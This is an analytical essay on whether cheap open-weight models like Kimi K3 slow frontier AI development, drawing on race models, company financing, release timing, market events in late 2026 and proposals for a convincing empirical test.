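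The two models give different results for short leads because they differ in how much it helps to be slightly ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the highest score wins everything, so a leader with a close competitor has to take great risks. In Gan's model, a lab that finishes a little late still has a good chance of winning.

Today's market looks more like Gan's contest, since customers on OpenRouter quickly switch to better models. In a race for sales, a release that cuts prices without bringing anyone much closer to the frontier should, if anything, slow the leader. A race toward AI that can do its own research may be more decisive, because a small lead could grow quickly once the leader's models are improving their successors. A release that helped a competitor catch up at that stage could make the leader speed up, even if it also eliminated much of the profit from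 winning.

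## What leaders did after losing pricing power

The race models give different answers depending on their assumptions, but Dean Ball makes a simpler, financial argument that open models slow AI development. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* identifies Ball as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he posted six observations about it on X (reposted in full by X user onusoz, 2026). He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they eventually "deter further AI capex," meaning capital spending on things like chips and data centers.

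According to cloudmagazin (2026), when people challenged Ball, he said he thinks open models spread existing capabilities about as fast as closed models do, but slow the development of new capabilities. In his view, companies have little reason to spend billions on a training run if a free model will soon match the result.

Ball also predicted that if open models came to dominate, governments would replace private investors and end up paying for AI as a public service. He wrote that when he worked in government, people had lobbied him for a federally funded data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models and give them away. If a government did spend that much, open models might change who pays for frontier AI development without slowing it.

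He also found Kimi K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. This weakens the argument, because a model that is expensive to run does less to hold down a leader's prices.

OpenAI would benefit if Washington became less enthusiastic about open models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, writes that Ball made similar comments before joining OpenAI. Mowshowitz agrees that open models reduce the financial reward for innovation, but he also sees a straightforward case that they speed up frontier progress because everyone can build on them. He thinks the lost reward would probably matter more if all frontier models had to be open, which was far from true in 2026.

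### Less profit and lower valuations

Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that a strong open model would leave the leading companies with less money. They would earn less profit to put into their next models, and investors would provide less in later funding rounds because they would expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. Lambert expects this to delay the most transformative AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

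Lower profit margins make it harder for a new model to earn back its development cost before newer models take its customers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if running a model takes 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, its annualized revenue a month after launch has to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost, or $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion for a model that cost $1 billion to develop. If competition lowers prices until running costs take 60 cents of each dollar, the same formula requires about $3.8 billion to $4.7 billion. The calculation is somewhat too strict, because developers often get several versions from one large training run and apply what they learn to later models.

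In 2025, the leading companies relied on investors to fund much of their research. Zhang and colleagues' accounts, based on figures compiled by Epoch AI, imply that OpenAI had about $3.5 billion of revenue left after the cost of running its models, and it spent $8.3 billion on computing for research. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left and spent $4.1 billion. Both also had to pay their staff. Losing investors' confidence would therefore have hurt them more than losing profit. Revenue has since grown so much that profit may matter more now.

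A company whose valuation falls can still raise the same amount of money, but it has to sell a larger share of itself. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to raise $50 billion by selling 5 percent of itself. If a rival's open release lowers its value to $700 billion, it can still raise $50 billion by selling about 7 percent. Existing shareholders end up with a smaller stake, but the company can train the same model on the same schedule. The lower valuation would slow development only if the owners refused to sell that much or new investors stopped buying.

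After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still planned about $325 billion in capital spending for the year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Zhang and colleagues cite. Those companies also build data centers to rent out, so their plans don't show how R1 affected spending on frontier models.

### Why the money might keep coming

Investors may put more money into a leader after an open release, because only being ahead still earns a premium. *Kimi*, an analysis of Kimi K3 by the venture capital firm Wing, gives figures from Vercel, a cloud company that routes requests to many models. Open models handled 29 percent of the tokens but received less than 4 percent of the spending. Anthropic handled 32 percent of the tokens and received 61 percent of the spending, so customers paid at least 13 times as much per token for its models as for open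 ones. Mowshowitz would pay ten times as much for Fable or Sol on a large share of his own work, even if Kimi K3 matched the previous generation of closed models.

The premium may not last. Open models' share of Vercel's tokens had nearly tripled in two months, and Wing expects spending to shift to them too unless products such as Claude's coding tools keep customers from leaving. Lower margins would make it harder for investors to recover the cost of training a leading model before rivals catch up.

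Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that the leading companies could do well even without charging a premium. When several suppliers sell the same thing, the price has to cover the running costs of the highest-cost supplier that customers still need. In its example, three suppliers can each produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. All three charge $20, so the lowest-cost supplier earns a profit of $100, the next earns $50, and the highest-cost one breaks even.

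Stratechery argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the low-cost suppliers. They run a model at a given level of capability for months before competitors match it, and they use their best models to make that model cheaper to run. By this account, their prices in July were high because they didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. Once they have more chips, they can charge less, sell far more and still pay for training.

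Nobody has published the costs needed to check this. Kimi K3's price advantage over Sol nearly disappeared when measured per test task, which fits Stratechery's doubt that Chinese models are cheaper to run. But this compares prices, and either company could have been charging well above its costs. A leader that serves many more customers also has to find chips for both them and its research.

Some companies can keep competing without AI profits. Lambert notes that Google and Meta have "the largest cash flows in the history of business," although both were behind when Kimi K3 appeared. If open models deprive mainly Anthropic and OpenAI of money, a company with a large advertising business could take the lead. That might slow progress less than Ball expects. But Meta's investments left it with little free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that large companies could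 fund frontier AI at current levels as free infrastructure, the way Google funds Android.

### Jump ahead or fall back

A leader's financing affects what it can afford, and its gain from moving first depends partly on how customers divide their spending. Zhang and colleagues estimated that division from OpenRouter sales and, in an appendix, used the estimates to study when developers release new versions.

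The example starts with three equally good closed developers, each with 27 percent of the market, and an open alternative with the other 19 percent. If one developer gets ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, its share rises to 46 percent. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 percent. Because the 19-point gain is larger than the 13-point loss, a developer does better by either jumping ahead or saving its money and falling back than by keeping pace.

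A better open alternative changes these rewards. The table's right column applies the same demand formula to the larger open share that Zhang and colleagues simulated for spring 2026.

| Developer's position | Share with open alternative at 19% | Share with open alternative at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations ahead | 46% | 37% |
| Level with the other two | 27% | 20% |
| 0.3 standard deviations behind | 14% | 10% |

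With the stronger open alternative, a developer that jumps ahead gains 16 points of market share instead of 19, and one that falls behind loses 10 instead of 13. Both changes modestly reduce the incentive to pay for a new model, as Ball would predict. These figures hold prices constant. If the leader also has to cut its price, each point of market share is worth less and the incentive weakens further. A growing market would make each point worth more and strengthen the incentive.

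Zhang and colleagues also simulate two developers that decide each month whether to release a new version of their model. Research advances at a fixed pace. Each release costs the same amount and brings the developer's model up to date with the latest research. If a developer doesn't release, its model falls another month behind. The paper compares this competition with a cartel that maximizes the developers' joint profit and a planner that also counts the benefits to customers.

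| Cost of a release, % of annual market revenue | Releases a year, competing | Releases a year, cartel | Releases a year, planner | Months after rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 5 |

In the simulation, the two developers never release in the same month. They take turns in the lead, and each waits until its model has aged enough to make another release worthwhile. Competition makes them release more often than a cartel would, especially when releases are cheap. When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of revenue, no stable pattern emerges, because each developer keeps changing its plan in response to the other's.

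Anthropic tended to release frontier models soon after its rivals did. It released eight of the 30 frontier versions that appeared on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026, and the median wait after a rival's frontier release was one week. If the rivals' 22 releases had been scattered randomly over those 116 weeks, the median wait would have been between three and four weeks. This suggests that Anthropic was responding to rivals, but eight releases is a small sample, and the whole industry may tend to launch at certain times of year.

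A week isn't long enough to train a frontier model, so Anthropic must have had these models nearly ready. The finding is therefore about when it chose to sell them. The simulation has the same limitation because it fixes the pace of research in advance. Neither the finding nor the simulation shows that competition made Anthropic do research faster. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many of the earlier releases came from open developers.

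### The record from July to December 2026

The months after Kimi K3 contain evidence for both sides, and every event has at least one explanation that doesn't involve open models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Google's shares fall 4.4% and Nvidia's more than 2% as Kimi K3 launches | Other news that day |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Competition with OpenAI |
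| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| October 8 | AI stocks fall | Doubts about OpenAI's reported revenue |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Replacement for the shelved model |
| November 18 | Google releases its fourth model in seven weeks | Catching up with closed rivals |
| November 19 | Anthropic goes public | Growing revenue, scarce shares |
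| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay in pretraining | Security and alignment |
| December 4 | OpenAI's revenue is reported as flat | A disappointing new model |

**Google's launches.** Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google seems to be speeding up, and it had plenty of reason to, since Lambert had ranked it seventh in July among developers by the quality of their best models. Four of the six developers ahead of it sold closed models, and the other two, Moonshot and Z.ai, released their models' weights.

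The number of launches also overstates how fast the frontier moved, because a developer can produce several models from the same underlying research. Google was competing on price as well as capability. Neon ranked third overall, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but as a coding agent it did about as well as Anthropic's models at roughly half the cost per task.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Some early testers disliked the model, and one preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

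The timing of OpenAI's slowdown doesn't fit the explanation that Kimi K3 simply took its customers. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Moonshot published K3's weights and OpenAI cut its prices early in the third quarter, but revenue didn't stop growing until after that quarter ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro could have contributed to the slowdown, since Moonshot began selling it on October 23. Amazon's open model, Ergo, couldn't have, because it came out in December. Forlini also mentions closed competitors, reporting that Google's Neon was taking market share on OpenRouter and Anthropic was doing well with business customers.

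The revenue figure is rough. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates annualized revenue, which usually means extending sales from a short period to a full year. A widely reported September figure of $70 billion turned out to count sales through partners in full. On October 8, AI stocks fell on a report that the real number was much lower (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

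The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. This is the closest example in the record of Lambert's second effect, in which investors see less long-term value and supply less money. Investors could also have been reacting to flat revenue, a weak model or OpenAI's losses. Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

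OpenAI's troubles, whatever their cause, hadn't yet forced it to spend less. The company expected to burn through $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at that rate. So a loss of investor confidence could take a long time to slow OpenAI's research.

**Anthropic's public offering.** Four months after Kimi K3, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares in the largest initial public offering ever. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company charged $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. About $79 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according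 to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026). By December 4, they were 45 percent above the offering price.

This is strong evidence that open models hadn't cut off the leader's funding, though they may still have lowered Anthropic's value. The offering also covered only about 5 percent of the company, so the limited supply of shares may have pushed up the price.

Anthropic also told investors that its leases and other contracts obliged it to spend $900 billion on computing, $70 billion of it within a year. The money from the offering would cover little more than the first year. A company with such commitments can't easily cut its spending when its prices fall. If open models deter spending, the company may first respond by signing fewer new contracts.

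AI stocks fell several times during the autumn, but news reports attributed the falls to causes other than open models. On November 5, the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the Democrats' midterm victory on data centers. On December 4, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. Forlini links those falls to the report about OpenAI's revenue and to turmoil at Nvidia. Cheap open models could have been one of many reasons investors doubted the returns on AI.

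OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) gives no commercial reason for the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later, so the decision delayed its new flagship but didn't stop work on the next model.

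Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the other delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised about $79 billion less than two weeks earlier, so a shortage of money is very unlikely to have caused the delay.

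Anthropic was also ahead. Fable 5.2 ranked above OpenAI's new model, and the best open model trailed the closed frontier by about three months. Several of the race models predict that a leader with some margin can wait. But a six-week delay is almost half of that gap, so Anthropic was taking some commercial risk if the delay carried through to its next release. The effect on AI progress may be much smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

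### What a convincing test would need

Comparing leaders before and after Kimi K3 isn't enough, because too much else changed. The period before K3 is also an imperfect baseline, since companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models when it appeared, according to Axios.

Zhang and colleagues show how such comparisons can mislead. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to price using the eight weeks after DeepSeek-R1's release, and the result looked precise. But when they repeated the calculation for other eight-week periods, they got about the same answer almost every time. The result reflected ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models and had little to do with DeepSeek. Anyone who claims that K3 changed a leader's behavior should likewise check whether the same change appears around dates when nothing important happened.

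Releases are hard to compare because they come so close together. On OpenRouter, an average of three comparable releases came out in the eight weeks after a typical release. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a new rival's quality and how much share an existing model lost over those weeks, probably because the releases' effects overlapped.

A better test would compare companies with different exposure to open models. Suppose one leader earns most of its money from coding work that open models can do, while another relies on consumer subscriptions and advertising. In this invented example, both increase their research computing by 20 percent a quarter before a major open release. Afterward, the exposed company's growth rises to 25 percent and the other's to 23 percent. Both may have sped up by three points because of new chips or competition with each other. The exposed company's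 additional two points would be the estimated effect of the open release.

The comparison would work only if the companies had been following similar trends beforehand. It would understate the effect if the less exposed company sped up to keep pace with the exposed one. With only three or four leaders, an unrelated event at one of them, such as a failed safety test, could easily change the results more than the effect being measured.

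The test should measure development directly, through the computing used for research, the start dates of large training runs and the progress of unreleased models. Launch dates are a poor measure because a company can hold back a finished model or release several versions of the same one. Anthropic now has to publish regular financial reports, which should make its research spending easier to follow, but no developer discloses how much of its research spending goes to each model.

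A comparison within one company could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could check whether a leader improves faster on work where open models are close behind, such as ordinary coding, than on work where they lag further, such as long, difficult tasks. Company-wide changes in funding or safety policy would affect both kinds of work. This wouldn't fully settle the matter, because the leading companies also want better coding models to speed up their own research.
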